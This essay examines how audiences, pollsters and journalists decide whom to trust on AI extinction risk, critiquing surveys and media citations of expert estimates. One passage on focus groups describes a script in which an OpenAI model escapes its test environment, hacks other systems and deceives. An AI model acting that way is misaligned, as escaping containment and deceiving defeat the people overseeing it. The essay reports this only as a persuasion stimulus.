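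People need a fairly accurate estimate of the probability of extinction to weigh a policy's drawbacks against its benefits. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 83 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 830,000. The higher probability could justify measures, such as halting AI development, that the lower one might not. Nobody has shown the skill needed to tell those two probabilities apart, so any policy argument that depends on the difference is weak.

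Deciding whether to investigate requires much less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares the situation with military planning, where officials prepare for a plausible and terrible attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. Expert opinion can help establish that a danger is plausible, particularly when experts give reasons that others can examine. AI differs in this respect from Narayanan and Kapoor's example of an alien landing, which no such reasons support.

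Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this use. They say that estimates often serve merely to signal that some group of experts thinks the risk is significant, and "if that's all they are, so be it". But they think numbers are poor even as signals, because people interpret them so differently. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that is about a thousand times too high for the label. They prefer the plain wording of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, though they strongly disagree with it.

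The two sides are furthest apart on what a government should do while nobody knows the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably make the risk worse. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

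They answer the wider objection by arguing that the burden of proof falls on people who want to limit others' freedom, so only those people have to justify their estimates. This is a political principle, not a finding about forecasting, so someone could accept everything they say about the numbers and still want AI companies to prove their systems are safe.

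## Whom the public accepts as an expert

Most people hear somebody on the news warn that AI could kill everyone. They can't check the forecast and never read the arguments over how to test forecasters, so they judge the person giving the warning.

Researchers who study persuasion usually divide a speaker's credibility into competence, which means being in a position to know the answer, and trustworthiness, which means being willing to tell the truth about it. Trustworthiness depends on honesty and on having other people's interests at heart. Members of the public seem to consider both competence and trustworthiness. *They never appear on TV* reports that people in South Africa and Germany, answering in their own words, named expertise, integrity and benevolence among the things that make a prominent scientist trustworthy. Some distrusted scientists who seemed too close to politicians, and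 a few distrusted scientists simply for being in the public eye.

A listener could reasonably rate the head of an AI company high for competence and low for trustworthiness. Sam Altman, for example, has access to OpenAI's unreleased models but also has a company to promote. The listener could reasonably give the opposite ratings to a campaigner who has no shares and no access to the models.

Distrusting Altman doesn't settle what a listener should believe, though, because a warning from him could be either an admission or an advertisement. A poll that gives each speaker a single trust score can't show how people interpret the warning.

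### The scientist with the wrong opinion

Audiences also disagree about how credible the same scientist is and what motives they suspect the scientist of having, according to *There is not one public*.

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tested how far people's values affect whom they accept as an expert. Their experiment, with about 1,500 American adults, covered climate change, nuclear waste disposal, and laws that let people carry concealed handguns, but not AI.

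Kahan and colleagues asked participants to imagine that a friend was trying to make up his mind on one of these issues and planned to read a book about it. Participants saw the author's photograph, a short CV and an extract. Each author was fictitious, with a doctorate from one leading university, a post at another and membership of the US National Academy of Sciences. The researchers varied the extract at random, so that the same author said either that the risk was high or that it was low or unproven. Participants then said whether they considered him a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

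The answers depended heavily on whether the author's position suited the participant's values. When the author described climate change as an established risk, people with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to accept him as an expert. When he had the same CV but called the evidence unsettled, the egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than the individualists to accept him. Answers on the other two subjects split similarly.

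Because the question combined "trustworthy" with "knowledgeable", the answers don't show whether participants thought the author was ignorant or dishonest. Some of the effect could also be sensible, since someone with good evidence that the climate is warming should think a little less of a scientist who denies it. But if everyone counts only the scientists they already agree with as experts, each side can sincerely report that most experts support it.

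Studies of climate change have mostly found that telling people about a scientific consensus doesn't only polarise them, and researchers have disputed a prediction drawn from this work that it would. So the experiment is a poor reason to stop publishing surveys of experts, even if some readers will reject the experts.

Whether people would treat experts on AI extinction in the same way depends partly on whether the subject becomes tied to their politics. In the United States, that had not happened by late 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, in which 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society. However, Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. They could therefore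 come to disagree about whether to trust the experts before they disagree about the risk.

### What pollsters have asked about AI

No major poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given Americans a list of university scientists, company leaders, government and campaigners and asked whom they believe about the risk of extinction from AI. Pollsters have mostly asked who should make decisions about AI, or who will use it responsibly.

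The largest of these polls is by YouGov, which questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Anthropic, which commissioned the poll, reported that only 15% trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* gives net trust, the percentage of people who trust a group minus the percentage who don't. CBS News polled Americans on government policy in 2026, and Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025, covers both companies and government.

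| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2025 | AI companies making decisions about AI | 15% trust them |
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | US companies developing and using AI responsibly | 59% have little or no confidence |
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | US government regulating AI effectively | 62% have little or no confidence |
| Morning Consult, 2026 | Various groups using AI responsibly | Net trust: AI companies −14, large technology companies −18, news organisations −22 |
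| CBS News, 2026 | US government policy ensuring appropriate use | About two-thirds doubt it |

In Morning Consult's poll, only respondents themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5) had positive scores. AI companies scored −14, higher than the federal government. Trust in business may be falling. Gallup (2026) found that Americans were less likely than in earlier years to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year.

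These questions are about conduct and power, which are closer to trustworthiness than to competence. They are also about institutions, whereas the warnings people hear usually come from individuals. Someone could oppose letting Anthropic set AI policy and still believe Evan Hubinger, who works there, when he puts the risk of extinction above 10%. A person who thinks AI companies are reckless has an extra reason to believe that their products are dangerous.

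The evidence is better for scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a national panel of US adults to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively. ScienceBlog gives some of the scores, presumably on a five-point scale where higher is better. AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists, and 2.67 for sharing the respondent's values, compared with 3.31.

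The main complaint was about prudence. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that people thought AI science was causing unintended consequences, and that their views didn't improve significantly from 2024 to 2025. This result is hard to apply to warnings about extinction, because a respondent who gives AI scientists a low score for prudence already suspects that they are making something they can't control, and an AI scientist who warns of losing control is agreeing with her. Some respondents may also take "AI scientist" to mean a professor, and others someone at OpenAI.

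People's general attitude to science seems to have little to do with how risky they think AI is. Eom and colleagues grouped respondents by how much authority they grant science, including how far they think scientists should take part in public decisions. Among those who grant it the most, 48.4% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 52.9% of those who grant it the least. Those who grant science the most authority expected more benefits, but the measure of authority includes a belief that science and technology are good for society, so some of that difference comes from how the groups were defined.

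None of these figures covers campaigners or measures how much the effect of an extinction warning depends on the kind of speaker who delivers it.

### Changing the speaker

Researchers can directly test whom the public accepts as an expert by giving every participant the same warning but telling different participants that it comes from different speakers. Very few such experiments have covered extinction risk, and none published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared scientists, company leaders, officials and campaigners.

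The nearest evidence comes from focus groups. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research company Engagious, describes two rounds, held in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants continually rate what they hear. In July, they heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

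For August, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models. In the script, an OpenAI model escapes its test environment, hacks others and engages in deception. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them.

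Engagious changed the message as well as the speaker, and rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, so an incident may persuade conservatives better than a chief executive does, but the focus groups don't establish that. For example, Engagious dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, argued instead that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the dangers sound like science fiction. Nobody heard the same warning from a professor, so conservatives may have doubted the three executives in particular, or may doubt anyone who predicts a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Focus groups are also too small to measure differences between groups precisely.

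Other researchers have tested different messages without testing who delivers them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people who read apocalyptic warnings stay concerned about AI's present harms, according to the University of Zurich. Neither study shows whether a professor or a chief executive would be the better speaker for a campaign. One team varied both the message and the speaker, using a scientist or a journalist, in a study of 2,142 Americans, but the topic was AI's environmental impact.

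A proper test would be affordable. Suppose that half of those who hear a warning from a professor believe it, and a researcher wants to be able to notice if a chief executive convinces 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, she needs about

2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

people for each speaker. With five speakers, each giving a warning to some people and a reassurance to others, that comes to 15,700 people, less than a third of the number YouGov questioned for Anthropic. She would need more to compare Democrats with Republicans reliably. She should also ask about competence and trustworthiness separately, which Kahan and colleagues did not, and include the reassurances because a speaker whom people believe about danger may not be one they believe about safety.

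### One speaker at Harvard

Kestin and Soares surveyed audience opinion before and after an event with Soares as the speaker and no second speaker for comparison. The organisers advertised the March 2026 event mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to the Harvard Book Store's mailing list. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

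The survey is reasonably good evidence that some people changed their answers during the evening. Even if nobody outside the 89 did, the 29 who raised their estimates of the risk were 16% of the audience. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, estimates rose by an average of 12 percentage points, and these people also gained the most confidence in their answers.

Newcomers may have accepted Soares as an expert because they knew too little to challenge him, or they may have been reacting to arguments they had never heard before and would have responded the same way to an anonymous pamphlet. The survey had no question about whether people found Soares competent or trustworthy, so the results fit both explanations. Soares also co-authored the paper, so he helped measure his own persuasiveness.

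The starting figures are rough, since someone who thought 41% and someone who thought 59% would both have chosen the 40–60% band, where the median lay. They are also a poor guide to public opinion, because the audience was self-selected. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about making extinction risk a global priority. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The surveys were up to three years apart, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates, but a gap that large shows that the audience at a Harvard lecture may differ greatly even from Harvard as a whole.

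The rise in estimates is also limited evidence about whom the public accepts as an expert, because the attendees chose to come. People who would have dismissed Soares immediately, as Kahan's participants did with experts they disagreed with, had little reason to attend. A national sample might have included many such people, and Soares might have raised its estimates less, or even lowered them.

### Who Pew called an expert

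Pollsters who compare the public with "AI experts" must first decide who counts as an expert. Pew Research Center counted people living in the United States whose work or research relates to AI and who had presented or published at any of 21 conferences in 2023 or 2024. It found 8,377 such people, emailed the 7,933 whose addresses it could get, and received usable responses from 1,013, about 13% of those emailed.

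Pew's list of conferences includes NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that AI Impacts uses, and FAccT, where researchers discuss fairness and accountability. It also includes industry events such as the AI and Big Data Expo, World Summit AI and the AI in Finance Summit New York. Speakers at these events may know a great deal about selling or using AI without having studied how it works, and many presumably have a product to promote. Pew wanted a wide range of perspectives, which is reasonable for a survey about AI in society, but its experts are a much looser group than ESPAI's machine learning researchers.

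Pew found that 56% of these experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Some of that 39-point gap comes from the high share of men in the expert sample. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women were positive, so an overall figure of 56% implies that roughly three-quarters were men. If half had been women, the figure would have been about 50% and the gap about 33 points. Women in the expert sample were still three times as likely to be positive as women in the general public (36% to 12%).

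Pew's recruitment could also have widened the gap. Its first invitations brought in very few completed surveys, so it rewrote them to be more appealing and to emphasise the topic, and later offered $25. Unlike AI Impacts' vaguer invitations, Pew's may have attracted AI enthusiasts, though they may also have attracted people worried about AI. Pew did not weight the answers and says they represent only the people who responded.

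Pew's definition probably doesn't fully explain the optimism, because O'Donovan and colleagues found similar optimism among people around the world who had written AI papers. Only 9% of them thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the UK public in a separate survey. Yet both groups most often picked the same three harms from a list: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

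None of Pew's main findings is about extinction, so the 56% can't show that experts think it unlikely.

Whether experts and the public differ in their trust in companies depends on which experts are surveyed. Pew found that 59% of the public had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of its experts at universities and 39% of those at private companies. Pew would have reported that experts and the public agree if it had sampled only universities, and a 20-point gap if it had sampled only companies.

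## How journalists and campaigners choose whom to cite

Pew's choice of conferences shaped what it could report about "AI experts", and people who quote surveys make further choices. Campaigners pick a group, a question and a statistic, and journalists often shorten the result to fit a headline. The most repeated claim about expert opinion on extinction, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of it, was both selected and shortened in this way.

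### Half of AI researchers

The claim comes from the 2022 round of ESPAI. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave early results for three questions about very bad outcomes. The oldest was how likely advanced AI's long-run effect was to be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer was 5%; 48% of respondents said at least 10%, and 25% said zero.

Grace thought "extremely bad" was ambiguous, so she added two questions about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for the question about future AI advances in general and 10% for the one about human inability to control advanced AI. That is odd, because the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the general one. Grace suggests that chance may explain the difference, since different people got the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Her post doesn't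 give the number who answered the control question, but it must be lower than the 738 who took the survey.

In 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, used the control question in their talk *The AI Dilemma*. In the transcript at The Singju Post, Harris says that 50% of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance that humans go extinct because we can't control AI. He compares this to boarding a plane when half of the engineers who made it say there is a 10% chance that everybody goes down.

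Harris had the share about right, because a median of 10% means that at least half of those who answered said 10% or more. But he left out the words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so he counted respondents who feared a bloodless takeover as predicting human extinction. He also presented the respondents' views as those of the whole profession. If he had used the general question, he would probably have had to say "fewer than half".

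Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* counts three uses of the survey in the talk and calls the claim false. It quotes a version in which half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" gave the 10% figure. That version is wrong because 700 is roughly the number who took the whole survey, not the number who answered this question. But "false" seems too harsh for the claim that half of those who answered gave that figure.

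The plane comparison is also flawed because aircraft engineers can study earlier crashes, while AI researchers have no earlier extinctions to study, and many of them have hardly thought about the subject. Harris also didn't mention the researchers who see no danger. They made up a quarter of those who answered the oldest question, although a share that size would persuade few passengers to board.

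The wording changed as the claim spread. In *Video Link*, a transcript of news anchor Lester Holt's 2023 interview with Harris and Raskin, Holt gives a more careful version. He says that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI could eventually lead to "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This matches the 48% figure and the question the researchers were asked.

BroBible's headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, leaves out the 10% figure, which makes it wrong in two ways. It understates how many respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was possible, since about three-quarters gave it a chance above zero. It will also probably make readers imagine people who are much more convinced than someone who says 10%.

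Later rounds of the survey allow a check on whether "half" was a fluke.

| Round | Outcome in the question | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 48% |
| 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment, any AI cause | Half or fewer (median 5%) |
| 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment, from inability to control AI | Half or more (median 10%) |
| 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 38% |
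| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, three versions | 41% to 51%, depending on the version |
| 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, three versions pooled | 51% |

In 2023, the claim Harris made famous held for only one version of the question. It has better support now, because the 51% comes from 1,489 people and doesn't depend on choosing one version. Portfolio wrote of the 2024 results that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction "or loss of power" at 10% or more, which restores most of what Harris left out. The phrase "AI researchers" is still too broad, because the 51% describes only the people who answered.

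### A median mistaken for a share

The news site Decrypt made the opposite error, reporting the median estimate of 5% as if only 5% of researchers saw a high chance of disaster. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against this reading, which it says would be much less alarming than the real result. If the median is 5%, half of the respondents said 5% or more. Nearly half said 10% or more, so a reader of Decrypt would have underestimated the size of that group about tenfold.

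The two errors are easy to make because the survey reports both shares of respondents and probabilities as percentages, often with similar values. A writer can avoid both errors by putting a noun after each percentage, as in "48% of respondents" and "a 10% chance".

Coverage of the 2023 round contained several other mistakes. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* calls the 5% median a mean, but the mean was 16.2%. The first line of Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* gives 5% as the chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. That figure came from a different question, and the question about losing control had a median of 10%. The headline also presents the median of a very wide range of guesses as a joint statement by the researchers.

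TIME's *Katja Grace* briefly and accurately reports that a majority of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or similarly severe outcomes. It uses the right statistic and includes the outcomes other than extinction.

Other outlets reported the same survey differently. The Decoder ran the headline *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* and began its article with whether AI development should slow down. About 35% of respondents wanted it slower and about 35% wanted it faster. Scientific American wrote about the survey's critics, some of whom objected that AI Impacts had left out the venues where researchers discuss AI ethics. Depending on the outlet, a reader in January 2024 could have come away thinking that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction, that they can't agree, or that the survey's results are exaggerated.

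### Choosing experts in autumn 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, many news organisations wanted to tell readers whether AI might kill everyone, but they turned to quite different people. Bloomberg relied on the Forecasting Research Institute's panels, according to the Greek news site Insider.gr. A CNN story that Scripps News republished set two people who expect disaster against three sceptics.

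| Outlet | Whom it chose | Headline or main answer |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | Named insiders and other worried people; unnamed optimists | "Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?" |
| CNN, in Scripps News | Soares and an ally against three named sceptics | How AI could cause the apocalypse, "according to some researchers" |
| Bloomberg, in Insider.gr | Panels of experts and superforecasters | Probably not, but the odds are worryingly high |
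| Svenska Dagbladet, in Omni | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Researchers are split |
| Cybernews, in Playtech | 103 researchers who had published on AI | Almost 40% want slower development |

The 10% in the Los Angeles Times headline is Evan Hubinger's estimate. He is the only person in the article who gives it, but the summary at the top attributes it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic". The summary also changes Hubinger's "next decade" to "this decade", the same mistake the blogger paddo made. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* used the same number in its headline but kept the ten-year timeframe and credited a single Anthropic researcher.

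The Los Angeles Times names six people who have warned about AI, including Coxon, Hubinger, Hinton and Bengio, but no optimists. It does include optimists' arguments, such as that people fixed the Y2K bug before it did much harm and that an AI would need human help to build anything in the physical world. But because the optimists are unnamed, readers can't find out what they know or who pays them, which are two of the things Goldman would want a layperson to consider.

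The CNN story names people who argue against doom. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Brown (2026) asked how software could physically kill 8.3 billion people. That question led Brown to specialists in microbiology, nuclear weapons and safety engineering, two of whom made much the same point about the physical world as the anonymous optimists in the Los Angeles Times. The point is more persuasive coming from Eric Xing, who has a doctorate in microbiology. The word "some" in the CNN headline also indicates that other researchers disagree, which the Los Angeles Times conveys only with a question mark.

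The people on the other side were Soares and Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project who used to work at Soares's institute. Neither works for an AI company, though the story opens by attributing the fear to people in the industry. Brown could have found someone between the two camps, such as a machine learning researcher who puts the risk at 5%, but that would have made the disagreement less clear.

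Bloomberg's figures, as reported by Insider.gr, are the panels' overall estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, so they don't depend on any one person. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.4%. The experts' estimate was about twice the superforecasters', compared with nearly six times in the 2022 tournament. The ratio fell mainly because this set of experts gave a lower number.

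Bloomberg had asked whether we will all die, but the panels were estimating the probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The probability of extinction must be lower, except in the unlikely case of an extinction too slow to count as a catastrophe. Going by the panels' numbers, the right answer to Bloomberg's question is therefore "probably not", and the panels would presumably have said so more firmly if somebody had asked them about extinction.

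Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 experts it had chosen itself, and only three of them (6%), all mathematicians at Chalmers, put the risk at 60–80%. Omni's headline describes researchers as split, which fits the three camps in the results. The web address of its article refers to an 80% risk, perhaps because an earlier headline did, but only the current headline reflects the views of the other 47 experts. Svenska Dagbladet also reported people who refused to give a number as a group in its results, which larger surveys rarely do.

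Cybernews also collected its own survey answers, and other outlets then chose which to report. Playtech reported in its headline that almost 40% of researchers called for a slowdown, while Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half favoured "slowing or stopping". Both figures match the survey, in which 39.2% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems and 15.7% wanted a temporary suspension, a total of 54.9%. However, "stopping" is a strong word for a temporary suspension.

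The percentages fit 56 people out of 102 who answered that question. Even if these 102 were a random sample of the profession, which they weren't, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.549 × 0.451 / 102) ≈ 0.097,

or about 10 percentage points either way. The true share could then be anywhere from 45% to 65%, so the survey can't show that more than half of AI researchers feel this way.

The survey results would also have supported a calmer headline. When asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% of Cybernews's respondents chose people misusing AI, 28.2% chose effects on society such as concentrated power, and only 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue aims their designers didn't intend.

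### Speed, fame and a number to quote

Journalists seldom explain why they called one expert and not another, but the articles suggest some practical reasons.

Whom journalists cite depends partly on how much time they have. Coxon resigned on 8 September, and two days later the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten published *Forsker sagde sit job op og kom med dommedagsprofeti* (Bundgaard, 2026), for which it had asked two Danish researchers whether people should worry. Two available local researchers are a sensible choice for a reporter with a day or two to write. They can explain the issue in the readers' language, but their agreement or disagreement is almost no evidence of what the field thinks.

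Chatbots are available even faster. Newsbeast's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude και Grok απαντούν σε ερωτήσεις* reports that Business Insider gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the same 230-word request to rank extinction scenarios using available expert analysis. It separately asked human experts a similar question. ChatGPT's answer included a claim about what "most AI researchers" think, which gives readers expert opinion second-hand, with no survey to check.

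Journalists don't have to explain why a famous person is worth hearing. Axios supported Hubinger's estimate by noting that some of AI's most influential figures had said similar things for years, beginning with Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%. That is useful context for readers who had never heard of Hubinger. But a journalist can always find famous people who agree with him if there are enough famous people to choose from, and Yann LeCun, who is also famous, disagrees.

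The International Business Times headline *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* applies one label to very different people. Hinton has a Nobel Prize, Eliezer Yudkowsky is known for his writing about AI danger, and Coxon, who is 27, had spent three years training models. Each may be worth listening to for different reasons, and the label "leading AI expert" hides those reasons.

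Giving a number also makes a person easier to quote, accurately or not. When Hinton said on the BBC that somebody else's figure of 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate", International Business Times kept his caveat that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* leaves out the caveat and reports that Hinton says there is a 10% chance, which presents the figure as his own forecast.

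Conflict probably also affects who gets cited. A disagreement between Soares and Xing is easier to tell as a story than 1,489 people's estimates scattered between 0% and 100%. But readers then see the two ends of the range and may assume that experts divide about equally between them.

### Both sides choose the same profession

The Center for Humane Technology says its 2023 talk was meant to pass on what people inside AI laboratories were telling its staff in private. It showed the slides to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. Yet the first of the talk's "major takeaways" on its website is the claim about half of AI researchers. That figure comes from ESPAI, and most of the researchers who answered that survey don't work at those laboratories.

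The group was well chosen for persuading people because it consisted of hundreds of people who publish on ordinary machine learning. An audience could more easily dismiss the safety researchers in Bensinger's survey as worriers.

People who think the talk of extinction is excessive have made use of the same profession. The University College London team that surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers published a summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, whose title continues "Our survey suggests not". The summary describes many computer scientists as "fixated" on the long-term threat and presents the survey as a very different picture. (The team are researchers more than campaigners, but in this piece they are arguing for a change of priorities.)

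The survey can't support that title. The 3% who named existential risk were giving their biggest worry, so many of the others may be concerned about it too. "Most AI researchers have a bigger worry than extinction" would have been accurate and still supported the team's case for paying more attention to present harms.

In both cases, the choice of question mattered more than the choice of group. Harris needed a question about probability, because a 10% chance of everyone dying is alarming even if people rarely think about it. The UCL team needed a question about priorities, because people rarely rank a remote or uncertain danger first.

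Both sides could find support in ESPAI. In its 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, a figure that a company could cite to reassure the public. Nearly half of that 68% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, which Harris could cite. A reader who sees only one of these figures has good reason to look up the other.

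### Writing it accurately

An accurate citation needs to name the people asked, the number who answered, the outcome, the statistic and the date. That sounds like a lot for a news story, but each of these fits in one sentence:

- **Machine learning researchers:** In December 2024, 51% of 1,489 researchers who had published at leading AI venues put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more.
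- **AI safety leaders:** In February 2026, 59 attendees of an invitation-only summit on existential risks gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause, before 2100.
- **Superforecasters:** In a tournament between June and October 2022, 88 people with strong forecasting records gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

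The first sentence gives no deadline because most of the respondents were asked a question without one. It also reports a share where the others report a median, so a writer who puts it next to them should point out the difference. If space is short, the sample size is the least harmful detail to cut from the first sentence, since the sample is large. In the second sentence, "59 attendees of an invitation-only summit" is the most useful detail for judging how to treat the 25%.

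Reporting two groups together is safest when both answered the same question at the same time. The 2022 tournament allows this, but writers often use only half of it. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, which is the AI experts' figure without the superforecasters'. Merging everyone into "117 forecasters" would be no better, because there were three times as many superforecasters as AI experts and the combined median would mostly reflect their views. A single sentence can keep the groups apart:

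In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters.
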